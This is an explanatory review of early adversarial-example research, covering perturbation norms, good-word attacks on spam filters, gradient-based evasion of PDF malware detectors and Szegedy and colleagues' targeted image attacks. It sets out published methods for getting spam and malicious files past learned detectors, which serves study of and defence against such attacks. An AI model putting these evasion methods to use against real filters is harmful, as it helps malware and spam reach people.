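# Adversarial examples and evasion attacks: the early experiments, and the difference between causing any error and causing a chosen one

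## What an attacker can change, and how the change is measured

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a trained machine-learning model give a wrong output. The alteration is often slight, such as faintly shifted colours in a photograph or a few innocent words added to a spam message. An evasion attack uses such an input against a model that has already been trained. Spam filters faced these attacks before the term "adversarial example" existed. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They changed images so little that people could hardly see the difference, yet every network they studied mislabelled them. A year later, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) proposed an explanation in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, and a way to compute the alteration in a single step. Many of the field's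 measurement practices go back to these two papers.

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model outputs any wrong class, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model outputs the wrong class the attacker chose. For example, an untargeted attack is enough for someone who wants a face scanner to fail to recognize them, but someone who wants to pass for a particular colleague needs a targeted attack.

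### From pixels to a label

A classifier is a function that maps an input to one label from a fixed list. For an image, the input is a vector, an ordered list of numbers. A grey-scale image of 28 by 28 pixels becomes 784 numbers, each the brightness of one pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. A colour image needs three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue.

A neural network does not go straight from this list to a label. It first computes one score for each class, and these scores are the logits. They can be any real numbers, positive or negative. A last step, the softmax function, turns them into positive numbers that add up to 1:

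pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zᵢ is the logit of class i and pᵢ is the probability the network assigns to it. With three classes and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the softmax gives probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The classifier's label is the class with the highest probability, which is always the class with the highest logit. The term "probability" is slightly loose, because the formula does not guarantee that a network is right in 67% of the cases where it outputs 0.67.

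Training requires a measure of how wrong an output is. This is usually the cross-entropy loss, −log p, where p is the probability the network gives to the correct class. In the example above, the loss is about 0.4 if the first class is correct and about 2.4 if the third is. The loss is zero if the network gives the correct class a probability of 1.

The gradient of the loss is the list of its rates of change with respect to a chosen set of variables. Training uses the gradient with respect to the weights, the adjustable numbers inside the network. The images stay fixed, and the training algorithm nudges each weight in the direction that lowers the loss. An attacker can instead hold the weights fixed and use the same procedure, backpropagation, to compute the gradient with respect to the input. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015)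 describes the early attacks on neural networks as applying training gradients to the input.

For a 28 by 28 image, the input gradient has 784 entries, one per pixel. If one entry is 0.5, brightening that pixel by 0.1 raises the loss by about 0.05, and darkening it by 0.1 lowers the loss by about the same amount. These estimates hold only for small changes, because the gradient changes with the image. An untargeted attacker changes the image to raise the loss for the correct label, while a targeted attacker changes it to lower the loss for the label they want.

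### When the attacker acts, and what they know

Evasion attacks leave the training data unchanged. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a terminology report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), distinguishes evasion from poisoning by the stage at which the attacker interferes. A poisoner inserts or modifies training samples, or tampers with the model's parameters (its weights and similar internal numbers), before deployment. An evader can change only the inputs to a finished model. With a spam filter, the poisoner plants messages in the mail the filter will learn from, while the evader rewrites the one message that has to get through. Backdoor attacks involve both stages, since they need a pattern planted in the training data and the same pattern in the later input.

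Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model and its parameters, so they can compute the input gradient exactly. In a black-box attack, the attacker does not know the parameters and may only be able to query the model and see its outputs. They have to estimate the gradient from many queries, or prepare the input on a stand-in model (a surrogate) and hope that it also works on the real one.

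Definitions of "white-box" vary. Vassilev and colleagues include the training data in what a white-box attacker knows, and they call everything between white-box and black-box "gray-box". The attack of Papernot and colleagues needs the architecture and weights but no training data, and most researchers would still call it white-box. Vassilev and colleagues also put the weaker attackers in a rough order. Some can collect similar training data and train their own model on it. Others can choose inputs and observe the outputs, much as a codebreaker might choose texts for encryption. The weakest have only a fixed set of input-output pairs that they did not choose.

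In many experiments the attacker has complete knowledge, which few real attackers have. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, defend this practice with Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography that a system should stay secure even if everything about its design except a replaceable key is public. The practice also makes sense because a model that withstands every attacker with full knowledge also withstands those who know less, while a model that withstands only less informed attackers may fail against one with full knowledge.

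### Three image collections

Most of the numbers in this field come from three sets of labelled images. MNIST (LeCun, Cortes and Burges, *The MNIST Database*) has 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits, in greyscale and 28 pixels square. CIFAR-10 (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*) has 60,000 colour photographs in ten classes, each 32 pixels square, with 10,000 set aside for testing. ImageNet, in the form researchers usually attack, has much larger photographs and 1,000 classes.

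Differences between image datasets affect what an attacker can do. An MNIST digit is close to pure black and white, so a fairly large change leaves it readable. ImageNet has many classes that resemble one another, so an untargeted attacker can succeed by getting one breed of dog classified as another.

### Measuring the perturbation

The perturbation r = x′ − x is what the attacker adds to the original input x to get the altered version x′. Some papers write it as η. To judge whether it is small, one has to reduce 784 or more changes to a single number, and there are several reasonable ways to do so. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, name three that attack papers use widely.

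The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the perturbation, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Szegedy and colleagues minimised this norm. The max norm, also written L∞, is the largest change to any single value, however many values change. Goodfellow and colleagues used it. The third measure, L0, counts the changed values. Papernot and colleagues preferred to change a few pixels heavily, and on MNIST their attack changed 4.02% of the input values on average, or about 32 pixels out of 784. For colour images, Carlini and Wagner count a pixel as one change if any of its three colour values differs.

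Szegedy and colleagues report their results in yet another unit, the root-mean-square (RMS) distortion:

RMS = √( Σ (x′ᵢ − xᵢ)² / n )

where n is the number of pixels, 784 for MNIST. This is the L2 norm divided by √n. To convert back one multiplies by √n, which for a 28 by 28 image is exactly 28. An RMS distortion of 0.06, typical of their MNIST results, is therefore an L2 length of 0.06 × 28, or about 1.7.

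The measures can rank the same changes in opposite orders, as four made-up perturbations of a 28 by 28 image show:

| Change | Values changed (L0) | L2 norm | Max norm | RMS distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every pixel shifts by 0.06 | 784 | 1.68 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Every pixel shifts by 0.25 | 784 | 7.0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| One pixel goes from black to white | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.036 |
| Twenty pixels go from black to white | 20 | 4.5 | 1.0 | 0.16 |

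The single flipped pixel is the smallest change in the table when measured by L2 length, but the largest possible change when measured by the max norm.

L2 length also depends on image size. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, with a square root of about 55, so an RMS distortion of 0.06 gives an L2 length of 3.3, compared with 1.7 on MNIST. L2 figures from datasets with different image sizes must therefore be converted before they can be compared. Max-norm figures don't need this conversion. Ordinary image files store brightness in whole steps from 0 to 255, and papers often write the max-norm limit as a fraction of that range. A limit of 8/255, about 0.031, lets every value change by up to eight steps.

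The limit on the perturbation's size is written ε (epsilon). An experimenter can fix ε and report the model's error rate when the attacker stays within it, as Goodfellow and colleagues did. Another method, used by Szegedy and colleagues, is to search for the smallest perturbation that works on each image and report the average size. Neither result can be calculated from the other.

### What "small" stands for

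Researchers use the norm of a change as a substitute for human judgment. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) defines an adversarial example as an input designed to cause a mistake "despite resembling a valid input to a human". If a change turns a 3 into something that anyone would read as a 5, a classifier that answers "5" has made no mistake. But no formula gives the label a person would choose, and asking people about every altered image is slow and costly. So researchers limit the norm and treat any change within the limit as one that would not alter a person's label. Carlini and colleagues rightly call this an assumption.

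The early papers had reasonable grounds for assuming that small changes leave the correct label unchanged. Szegedy and colleagues reasoned that imperceptibly small changes do not normally alter what an image shows. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that a classifier should ignore a pixel change smaller than 1/255 of the pixel range, because it is lost when the image file is saved. On MNIST they allowed a far larger ε of 0.25, arguing that each pixel there roughly encodes ink or no ink, and they noted that people can easily read the altered digits.

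The assumption fails when the allowed change is large enough. With a max norm of 0.5, an attacker can turn every image into the same flat grey. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, looked for failures below that point. They altered MNIST digits using the closest images from other classes, kept the changes within a limit ε, and showed the results to people. An attempt succeeded if more than 70% of the viewers agreed on a new label. The automated method succeeded on 21% of images at ε = 0.3 and 37% at ε = 0.4. Versions made by hand succeeded on 88% at ε = 0.4.

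These images were built to change people's answers, so the percentages do not measure how often an ordinary attack does so by accident. They do show that a change within the limits then in regular use on MNIST can change the correct label. One defended model was mathematically guaranteed to give the correct answer on 87% of test images under any change up to 0.4. On the handmade images it agreed with people only 12% of the time, because it kept its original answer, as guaranteed, after the correct answer had changed.

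There is some evidence from CIFAR-10 on how often attacks accidentally change an image's correct label. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) ran a standard set of attacks at 8/255 against their best model, trained to resist such attacks. It misclassified 2,629 of 10,000 test images. Three people and the language model GPT-4 then labelled those images, and by the researchers' criterion 727 of them, or 28% of the apparent errors, no longer fitted their original label. This is a rough estimate because all three people were members of the research team. It probably does not apply to undefended networks either, since earlier work had found that people are more easily fooled by images made against a model trained to resist attacks.

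A change to an image can be visible without altering the image's correct label. In the human trials of *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), observers picked out altered images more than 80% of the time when the limit on the change was 8/255. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) applies the same limit to models that take both images and text, and does not claim the changes are invisible. On one perceptual measure, its average change was about as large as the change from cropping two pixels from an image and resizing it.

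Tramèr and colleagues prove that a perfect distance measure for images would be as hard to build as a perfect classifier. Such a measure would always place images with the same label closer together than images with different labels, so anyone could classify a new image without error by finding its nearest labelled neighbour. Norms remain in use because they are exact and easy to compute. Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026), in *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary Lp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, find that researchers still use a few familiar norms by default and often choose ε arbitrarily. Outside images, a norm may not be needed. For altered malware, the test is whether it still works as malware, however many bytes have changed.

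## Attacks on spam and malware filters, 2004 to 2013

Spammers began rewriting their messages to get past learned filters soon after those filters came into use, so the earliest evidence on evasion comes from spam. Many filters of the early 2000s used naive Bayes, a method that counts how often each word has occurred in past spam and in past legitimate mail (often called ham). The filter gives a new message a score:

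score = log [P(spam) / P(ham)] + Σᵢ log [P(wordᵢ | spam) / P(wordᵢ | ham)]

A naive Bayes filter blocks a message if its score is above a threshold. With natural logarithms, a word that is twenty times as common in spam as in ham (legitimate mail) adds about 3.0 to the score, and a word that is ten times as common in ham as in spam subtracts about 2.3. Two of the ham words therefore more than cancel the spam word. The method is called "naive" because it treats words as independent of one another, so a ham word lowers the score even in a meaningless list at the end of the message.

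### Good words and image spam

Spammers could disguise words typical of spam or add innocent ones. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2014), in *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments*, give the example of writing "cheap" as "che4p". This works until someone retrains the filter on captured spam, after which "che4p" counts as a spam word too. People disagreed more about whether adding innocent words could work. Paul Graham, an early advocate of Bayesian filters, argued in 2002 that the most innocent words are the names of a person's friends and terms from their job, which differ for each recipient and which a spammer cannot know.

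John Graham-Cumming, who wrote the mail filter POPFile, tested on his own mailbox whether added words could get spam past a filter, and presented the results at the MIT Spam Conference in 2004. *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Graham-Cumming, 2006) describes the tests. He first added random words to a short spam message, and only 0.04% of the altered messages got through. He then used a second filter to attack the first. He sent 10,000 spam messages to a single user, each with random words added and a "web bug", a remote image that showed him whether the message had arrived. Whenever one had, he trained the second filter on the words in it. This gave him a small set of words that could get a spam message past the first filter.

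Graham-Cumming considered the attack workable but impractical, since it took 10,000 messages to learn one person's vocabulary and anyone can stop it by blocking remote images. In an online exchange that February, *spam classification breaker*, Graham-Cumming (2004) also reported an easier way to find good words. He had collected uncommon words that appeared near his email address on the web, and found that around 40% of them were "pure ham". They worked less well than the words from the 10,000 messages, but a spammer could gather them without any feedback from the filter.

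Graham-Cumming called these attacks "poisoning", but today they would be called evasion. He also tried poisoning in the modern sense, on a filter that retrained itself on every message it classified. He needed 341,700 extra messages to get 101 of 3,417 spam messages through.

By 2006 spammers were evading text filters with image spam, which put their text into attached pictures. Filter makers responded with software that reads text in images and with signatures of known spam pictures, but spammers defeated both by adding random noise. In *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field, Biggio and Roli (2017) note the irony that this noise resembled the kind used in CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep spam programs out. The next filters used classifiers trained on visual features. Image spam later declined, but Biggio and colleagues consider it debatable whether the filters were the reason,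 because pictures also took longer to generate and more bandwidth to send.

There are better measurements of good-word insertion. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, a 2005 conference paper, Lowd and Meek trained a naive Bayes filter and a maximum entropy filter on 500,000 messages labelled by Hotmail users. Maximum entropy also gives each word a weight, but chooses the weights to separate spam from legitimate mail as well as possible. They set both filters to block 10% of legitimate mail, a high rate that they attributed partly to labelling errors, then calculated how many added words would get half of the blocked spam through.

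Random dictionary words made messages look more like spam, probably because so many spammers were already using them. Words that are common in news articles or Usenet posts but rare in spam worked much better, and an attacker can find those without contacting the filter. An attacker who can send test messages through the filter can do better still. Lowd and Meek's method starts from a legitimate message and changes it word by word towards a spam message until the filter blocks it, which leaves a message just over the filter's threshold for spam. The attacker then adds dictionary words to it one at a time, and any word that gets the message through is a good word. A longer version of the search also ranks the good words by strength.

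| Source of the good words | Naive Bayes: words needed (test messages) | Maximum entropy: words needed (test messages) |
|---|---|---|
| Public text, no contact with the filter | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| First good words found by testing | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| Strongest good words found by testing | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

The maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes on ordinary mail, but an attacker who could test the filter needed fewer words to get past it because of how it weighted them. The word it treated as the strongest sign of legitimate mail supplied 63% of what a typical blocked message needed to get through, compared with 13% for naive Bayes.

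Retraining was the only remedy that Lowd and Meek found effective. When attackers could add up to 100 words to a message, the naive Bayes filters blocked 63% to 87% less spam, and the maximum entropy filters blocked over 99% less. After Lowd and Meek retrained the filters on attacked messages, both types blocked about as much spam as they had before the attacks. However, the attacker in this test kept using the old word list. Lowd and Meek say they "assume (and hope!)" that defenders can retrain faster than spammers can find new words.

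### Evasion as a game

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, described the contest between spam filter and spammer mathematically as a game between two players, Classifier and Adversary. Classifier gains by labelling messages correctly and loses by mislabelling them. Adversary gains when a spam message gets through but is penalised for every change to the message, because a spammer has no use for one so heavily altered that it no longer sells anything.

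The gap is the amount by which a message's score exceeds the threshold. Each available change i lowers the score by Δᵢ and costs cᵢ. Adversary does best by finding the set of changes with the lowest total cost whose Δᵢ add up to at least the gap, and by leaving the message alone if even that set costs more than getting through is worth. With unequal costs this is a version of the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case quickly. Dalvi and colleagues avoided this difficulty by rounding the scores. If every added word costs the same, Adversary doesn't need to search and can add words one at a time, starting with those that lower the score most, until the gap is closed.

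The same reasoning applies to any linear classifier, whose score has the form

g(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

where xᵢ might record whether word i is present and wᵢ is its weight. Naive Bayes can be written this way. A word's weight is the same whatever else the message contains, so one ranked list of words serves for every message. Suppose the gap is 3.0 and the available good words have weights of −1.5, −1.0 and −0.6, followed by hundreds at −0.05. The first three words are enough, while an attacker using only the weak words would need sixty. According to Biggio and Roli, researchers had proposed a matching defence before 2010, which was to train filters with more even weights so that an attacker would have to change more words.

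Dalvi and colleagues tested their model on 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages, and let Adversary add up to 20 words to each spam message. A standard naive Bayes filter missed 94 of the 481 before the attack and all 481 after it. Classifier then responded with a new filter that accounted for the chance that each incoming message was a disguised version of some other spam message, and it missed only 93. When Adversary replaced words with synonyms instead of adding new ones, the standard filter missed 408 and the new filter 164.

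This recovery depends on generous assumptions. Each player knows the other's costs and gains, Adversary knows the standard filter's exact probabilities, and Adversary plans against that filter without expecting it to change in response. Dalvi and colleagues also let the two sides keep taking turns, and the game never stabilized. The filter treated the words Adversary added in one round as suspicious in the next, so Adversary dropped them, and once they were out of use, the filter treated them as good words again.

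### Finding cheap changes by querying

Real spammers rarely know a filter's probabilities. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) therefore studied what an attacker can achieve by submitting messages and seeing which ones the filter blocks. Their attacker starts with one blocked message, one accepted message and a way to score how undesirable each change to a message is. The attacker doesn't have to reconstruct the whole filter, only to find an accepted message with the lowest possible score, or one within a fixed factor of the lowest. The number of queries must not grow too quickly as the number of features increases.

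Lowd and Meek prove that this is feasible to any desired precision for a linear classifier with continuous features. The attacker first finds a point close to the boundary, then estimates each feature's weight by changing that feature until the label flips. The best attack then changes only the feature with the highest ratio of weight to cost, because changing any other feature lowers the score less for the same cost.

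The problem is harder when the filter records only whether each word is present, because an attacker can add each word only once and will usually need several. Lowd and Meek prove that even deciding whether a given word can ever affect the label is NP-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems whose solutions are easy to check. Their algorithm doesn't require deciding this. It starts with the accepted message and undoes its differences from the spam message the attacker would ideally send, one at a time, keeping each reversal if the filter still accepts the result. It also tries to replace two remaining changes with one. If all changes count equally, the final message needs at most twice the minimum number of changes.

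The algorithm did better than this guarantee on the Hotmail data. With a dictionary of 23,000 words, the median disguise took 23 changes against naive Bayes and 10 against maximum entropy. More than half of the disguises were within 17% of the fewest possible changes, and none exceeded that minimum by more than 50%. But disguising a single message took a median of 261,000 queries against naive Bayes and 119,000 against maximum entropy. The search also failed to start in 16.3% of the runs against naive Bayes and 27.6% of those against maximum entropy.

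### Why non-linear classifiers looked safer

All these attacks depend on each feature having a fixed weight. In a non-linear classifier, the effect of one feature depends on the others, so no single ranked list works for every input. One example is the support vector machine (SVM) with an RBF kernel. It scores an input by its similarity to stored training examples:

g(x) = Σᵢ αᵢyᵢ exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²) + b

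Here yᵢ is +1 for a malicious example and −1 for a legitimate one, αᵢ is that example's learned importance, and γ controls how quickly similarity falls with distance. Adding the same keyword to two files can move one towards the malicious examples and the other away from them.

In 2013, Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov built a detector for malicious PDF files and tried to evade it. Biggio and Roli quote them as reporting that the most aggressive attack they could conceive succeeded on only 0.025% of malicious files (one in 4,000) against an SVM with an RBF kernel. Šrndić and Laskov could not rigorously explain this, but suspected that the kernel's non-linear transformation protected the classifier because it is hard to invert.

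The figure came from a single attack, which Biggio and Roli argue suited linear classifiers but was too simple for non-linear ones. An attacker doesn't have to invert the transformation, only to know which small change lowers the score at the current point, and the gradient of g shows this. The gradient is the same list of weights everywhere for a linear classifier, but the attacker has to recompute it after each step for a non-linear one. Šrndić and Laskov later used such a gradient attack themselves and found that non-linear PDF detectors were vulnerable after all.

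### Following the gradient

The attack they used came from Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a paper that first appeared in 2013. It applies to any classifier with a usable gradient. Let g(x) be positive for inputs that the classifier labels malicious and negative for those it labels legitimate, and let x⁰ be the malicious sample that the attacker wants to disguise. The attacker solves

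minimise g(x), subject to d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max

where d measures the amount of change and d_max is the most the attacker can afford. The search runs as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of g at the current point and scale it to length 1.
2. Take a small step in the opposite direction, which lowers g.
3. If the new point is farther than d_max from x⁰, project it back onto the edge of the allowed region.
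4. Repeat until the steps bring almost no further improvement.

The search continues after g turns negative, because a defender could move the threshold slightly and catch a sample that had barely crossed the boundary.

Following g alone has a weakness. Training shapes the classifier only where there are training examples, so g can take almost any value in the empty regions between and beyond them. The search may get stuck there at a point that the classifier still labels malicious. An attacker who has only an estimate of g has a further problem, because the estimate is least reliable in those regions. Biggio and colleagues therefore added a "mimicry" term that draws the search towards known legitimate samples:

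F(x) = g(x) − (λ/n) Σᵢ k((x − xᵢ)/h)

The sum runs over n legitimate samples xᵢ. The function k is large when x is close to xᵢ, h sets how quickly k falls off with distance, and λ sets how much resemblance to the legitimate samples matters compared with a low score. With λ = 0, the attacker minimises g alone. A larger λ usually makes the route less direct and requires more changes, but the classifier is more likely to actually label the result "legitimate".

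They first illustrated the attack on MNIST, with the digit 3 as the malicious class and 7 as the legitimate one. The classifier was a linear SVM trained on 100 images. The brightness changes across all pixels could total at most 5,000 steps on the 0-to-255 scale, about the same as turning 20 pixels from black to white. Without mimicry, the altered 3 only weakly resembled a 7, but the classifier accepted it as one. With λ = 10, the result looked like a mixture of the two digits. Mimicry was unnecessary against this classifier and made g fall more slowly.

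### The PDF experiment

The main test used 500 malicious PDF files from a public collection and 500 harmless ones from the web. Biggio and colleagues split them at random into equal training and test sets five times and averaged the results. A PDF is built from objects labelled with keywords, and the detectors used only the number of times each of about 100 keywords occurred. Removing an object can break the file, but adding one is easy because the format lets a user append a new version. The attacker could therefore only increase the counts, and d_max was the number of keywords added. Biggio and colleagues set the detectors to raise a false alarm on 0.5% of harmless files.

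The linear SVM almost always failed after 5 to 10 additions. Because its gradient is constant, the attack kept adding the same keyword, usually /Linearized, until the count reached its cap of 100, then moved to the next best keyword. SVMs with an RBF kernel took somewhat more additions to evade.

Neural networks with one hidden layer seemed much more robust, but this was largely a failure of the search. The network's output passes through a sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. By the chain rule, every entry of the gradient then contains the factor

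g(x)(1 − g(x))

where g(x) is the network's output before one subtracts the decision threshold. At an output of 0.5 the factor is 0.25, but at 0.999 it is about 0.001. A file that the network confidently labels malicious therefore lies on an almost flat plateau, where a step changes the score so little that the search soon stops. The hidden units also use sigmoids, which can flatten the gradient further.

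The mimicry term still has a slope on this plateau because it depends on distances to legitimate files, not on the network's output. With λ = 500, the attack evaded the neural networks far more often. Their apparent robustness had come from an uninformative gradient. Mimicry also helped against some of the RBF classifiers, but it made the attack on linear SVMs less successful for the same number of additions.

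Biggio and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew the keywords and the type of classifier but had neither the trained model nor its training data. This attacker collected 100 other files, labeled them using the target's outputs, and trained a surrogate on them. Inputs prepared against the surrogate evaded the real detector only slightly less often than those of an attacker with full knowledge. Later surrogate attacks on deep networks built on or rediscovered this finding. However, imitating the target was fairly easy here because the surrogate was the same type of model and used the same features.

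These experiments changed keyword counts, and the researchers argued that it is straightforward to produce a file that matches the new counts, for example by inserting comments to raise the /Comment count. For detectors with more complex features, turning the desired numbers back into a working file can be much harder.

### Who came first

Many later papers treat the work of Szegedy and colleagues as the beginning of the field. Biggio and Roli call this a misconception and date the first adversarial examples to the spam attacks of 2004 and 2005. They add that the field had its own workshop by 2007, and that deep-learning researchers independently rediscovered methods such as surrogate models and repeated gradient steps with projection. Biggio has an obvious interest in the matter, since he co-wrote both the 2013 attack and this history, but the dates support the main claim. By 2005, researchers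 had described evasion mathematically, measured it on real mail and proved results about using queries to find small changes that evade a classifier.

Biggio and Roli also make the narrower claim that the 2013 paper contained the first adversarial examples on MNIST against non-linear algorithms. This is doubtful, because the paper describes the classifier in its digit example as a linear SVM. Its non-linear results come from the PDF files.

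According to Biggio and Roli, Szegedy and colleagues were instead trying to find out what deep networks had learned, and expected that changing a label would require visible changes to the object or its background. The spam and malware studies had not suggested that barely visible changes would be enough either. A spammer's extra words are in plain view, and their number matters only if they spoil the sales pitch. The changes to the 3 were also visible. The security researchers therefore have the better claim to have identified the problem of evasion and developed the gradient attack on non-linear classifiers, but the extreme sensitivity of accurate image networks was a new discovery.

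A spam filter has two labels, so there is only one wrong answer for each message. The distinction between untargeted and targeted attacks therefore began to matter only with image networks, which have many classes. Security researchers of the time used "targeted" differently, for attacks aimed at particular samples or users.

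## Szegedy et al. (2013): searching for the smallest change that alters the label

The image experiments began as a study of how deep networks represent what they have learned. Earlier researchers had tried to interpret a single unit, one of the many numbers a layer computes, by collecting the images that gave it the highest values. Szegedy and colleagues found that random combinations of units produced collections that looked just as meaningful, and concluded that the information lies in the layer as a whole.

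Their second finding concerned nearly identical images. Supporters of deep networks had argued that many layers let a network recognise an object from a new viewpoint, even if the pixels resemble no training image. They took for granted the easier case, that an image very close to a training image x gets the same label. In symbols, there should be some radius ε such that the network gives a high probability to the correct class for every x + r with ‖r‖ < ε. This was a reasonable expectation, since older methods such as the RBF-kernel SVM rely on the same assumption. Szegedy and colleagues tested it by searching for the closest image that gets a different label.

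Szegedy and colleagues presented the paper at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) in 2014. Ten years later, ICLR (2024) named it runner-up for the conference's first Test of Time award and credited it with helping to start research on attacks and defences.

### The nearest image with another label

Let f be the classifier, x an image and l a label other than the one f gives to x. The attacker wants to solve

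minimise ‖r‖₂, subject to f(x + r) = l and 0 ≤ xᵢ + rᵢ ≤ 1 for every i

The last condition, called the box constraint, keeps every pixel value within the range allowed in a real image. The problem is to find the smallest change that produces a given label, whereas Biggio and colleagues had limited the size of the change and minimised the score.

The label l is fixed in advance, so the attack was targeted from the start. *Adversarial Examples*, a 2017 survey of attacks and defences, calls it "the general targeted problem". Fixing the label also makes the mathematics easier. A linear classifier assigns l to an image when l's logit is larger than all the others. The images that meet this condition form a convex region, meaning that the straight line between any two points in the region stays inside it, and finding the nearest point of such a region is a standard problem. The images with any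 wrong label usually form a region that is not convex, so an attacker who will accept any error faces a non-convex problem even against a linear model, as Tabacof and Valle (2015) point out in *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images*. The attacker can instead run one search per wrong label and keep the smallest change found, but this takes 9 searches on MNIST and 999 on ImageNet, which Tabacof and Valle considered too much computation.

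The condition f(x + r) = l is awkward for a neural network, because the label stays the same under almost every tiny change and then jumps. It gives the search no slope to follow. Szegedy and colleagues therefore replaced it with a penalty:

minimise c|r| + loss(x + r, l), subject to 0 ≤ xᵢ + rᵢ ≤ 1 for every i

If the loss is the cross-entropy for label l, the search also avoids part of the difficulty that Biggio and colleagues had where a neural network's output is nearly flat. Even when the network assigns l a probability close to zero, this loss falls at a rate of nearly 1 per unit increase in the logit of l.

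The constant c sets the price of a longer perturbation. Suppose there are two classes, the logit of l is 3 behind, and each unit of length in the best direction closes the gap by 2. The label then changes at a length of 1.5. If the penalty uses the squared length, the minimisation gives the following results:

| c | Length of the resulting perturbation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | Too short, the label stays |
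| 1/3 | 1.50 | Exactly on the boundary |
| 0.1 | 2.15 | The label changes, but the perturbation is longer than necessary |

The attacker doesn't know the right c in advance, so a line search repeats the whole minimisation with different values. Szegedy and colleagues describe it as a search for the minimum c that works, but this seems to be a slip. Since c multiplies the length, the shortest successful perturbation comes from the largest c that still changes the label. Carlini and Wagner restate the method with the squared length and look for the c that gives the smallest distance. Tabacof and Valle weight the loss instead of the length, so they need the smallest constant that works. They double it until the attack succeeds, then repeatedly halve the interval between a value that fails and one that succeeds.

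For each c, the minimisation uses L-BFGS, a limited-memory version of a method named after Broyden, Fletcher, Goldfarb and Shanno. The gradient gives the downhill direction, and the curvature (how quickly the gradient changes) indicates how far to go. A full table of curvatures for a colour image of 221 by 221 pixels would have about 21 billion entries, so L-BFGS estimates the curvature from its most recent steps. The box-constrained version also keeps every pixel in range. Tabacof and Valle's implementation kept the 15 most recent steps and allowed at most 150 iterations. They note that such methods are rarely used to train networks but are practical for an attack, because an image has far fewer values than a large network has weights.

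The result is still approximate, because a neural network's loss has many local minima and the search may settle in one that is not the lowest. Anyone can check that the altered image gets the label l, but a smaller perturbation may exist, so the reported distances are upper limits on the smallest possible ones. Szegedy and colleagues say that the penalty method would be exact for a convex loss. That is right for two classes, but with more, the loss does not fully determine the label, because l can tie with one other class at a loss of 0.69 or with two others at a loss of 1.10.

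### Ostriches, cars and digits

The best-known result concerns AlexNet, which won the 2012 ImageNet competition. Szegedy and colleagues published photographs that AlexNet had labelled correctly, each beside an altered version that looks the same and an image of the difference between the two, magnified ten times. AlexNet labelled every altered photograph "ostrich, Struthio camelus". They chose the examples at random and did not select among the results afterwards.

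The average distortion over 64 images was 0.0065. On the usual scale of 0 to 255, that is a typical change of about 1.7 brightness steps per value. For a 224 by 224 pixel colour image, it is an L2 length of about 2.5.

Ostrich is one of 1,000 classes and is unrelated to most of the photographs, so this result is much stronger evidence than a confusion between two breeds of dog. But testing a single target label doesn't show whether other labels are equally easy to reach. Tabacof and Valle later ran the attack on OverFeat, another ImageNet network, with 25 photographs of five kinds of subject and five target labels (schooner, bolete mushroom, hook, lemur and safe). The 125 altered images were virtually indistinguishable from the originals.

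Szegedy and colleagues also tested a network of about a billion parameters, trained on about ten million unlabeled YouTube images. They trained a car detector on its last layer, and slight changes to pictures of cars made the detector miss the cars. Like a spam filter, the detector chooses between only two labels, so there is no distinction between targeted and untargeted attacks.

Szegedy et al. give their most detailed figures for MNIST, where they attacked six models and measured the average distortion needed to reduce accuracy on the training digits to zero. Three were linear and differed only in weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training. Two were networks with two hidden layers of sigmoid units. The last was a linear classifier on top of an autoencoder, a network that learns features by reconstructing its own input.

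| Model | Test error | Average distortion (RMS) | Same distortion as L2 length | Errors under random noise of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, weak decay | 7.4% | 0.062 | 1.7 | 5.0% |
| Linear, medium decay | 9.4% | 0.10 | 2.8 | 10.1% |
| Linear, strong decay | 20% | 0.14 | 3.9 | 18.3% |
| Two hidden layers of 100 units | 1.64% | 0.058 | 1.6 | 0% |
| Two hidden layers of 200 units | 1.54% | 0.065 | 1.8 | 0% |
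| Autoencoder features, 400 units | 1.9% | 0.086 | 2.4 | 0.8% |

Szegedy and colleagues count any wrong answer as a success when they report these distortions, even though their search aims at a particular label. They give no rule for choosing l on MNIST and do not report how often a digit received the intended label. The same is true of their tables on whether altered digits also cause errors in other models. Most of the paper's statistics therefore describe untargeted success, and its clearest evidence for targeted attacks is the ostrich pictures.

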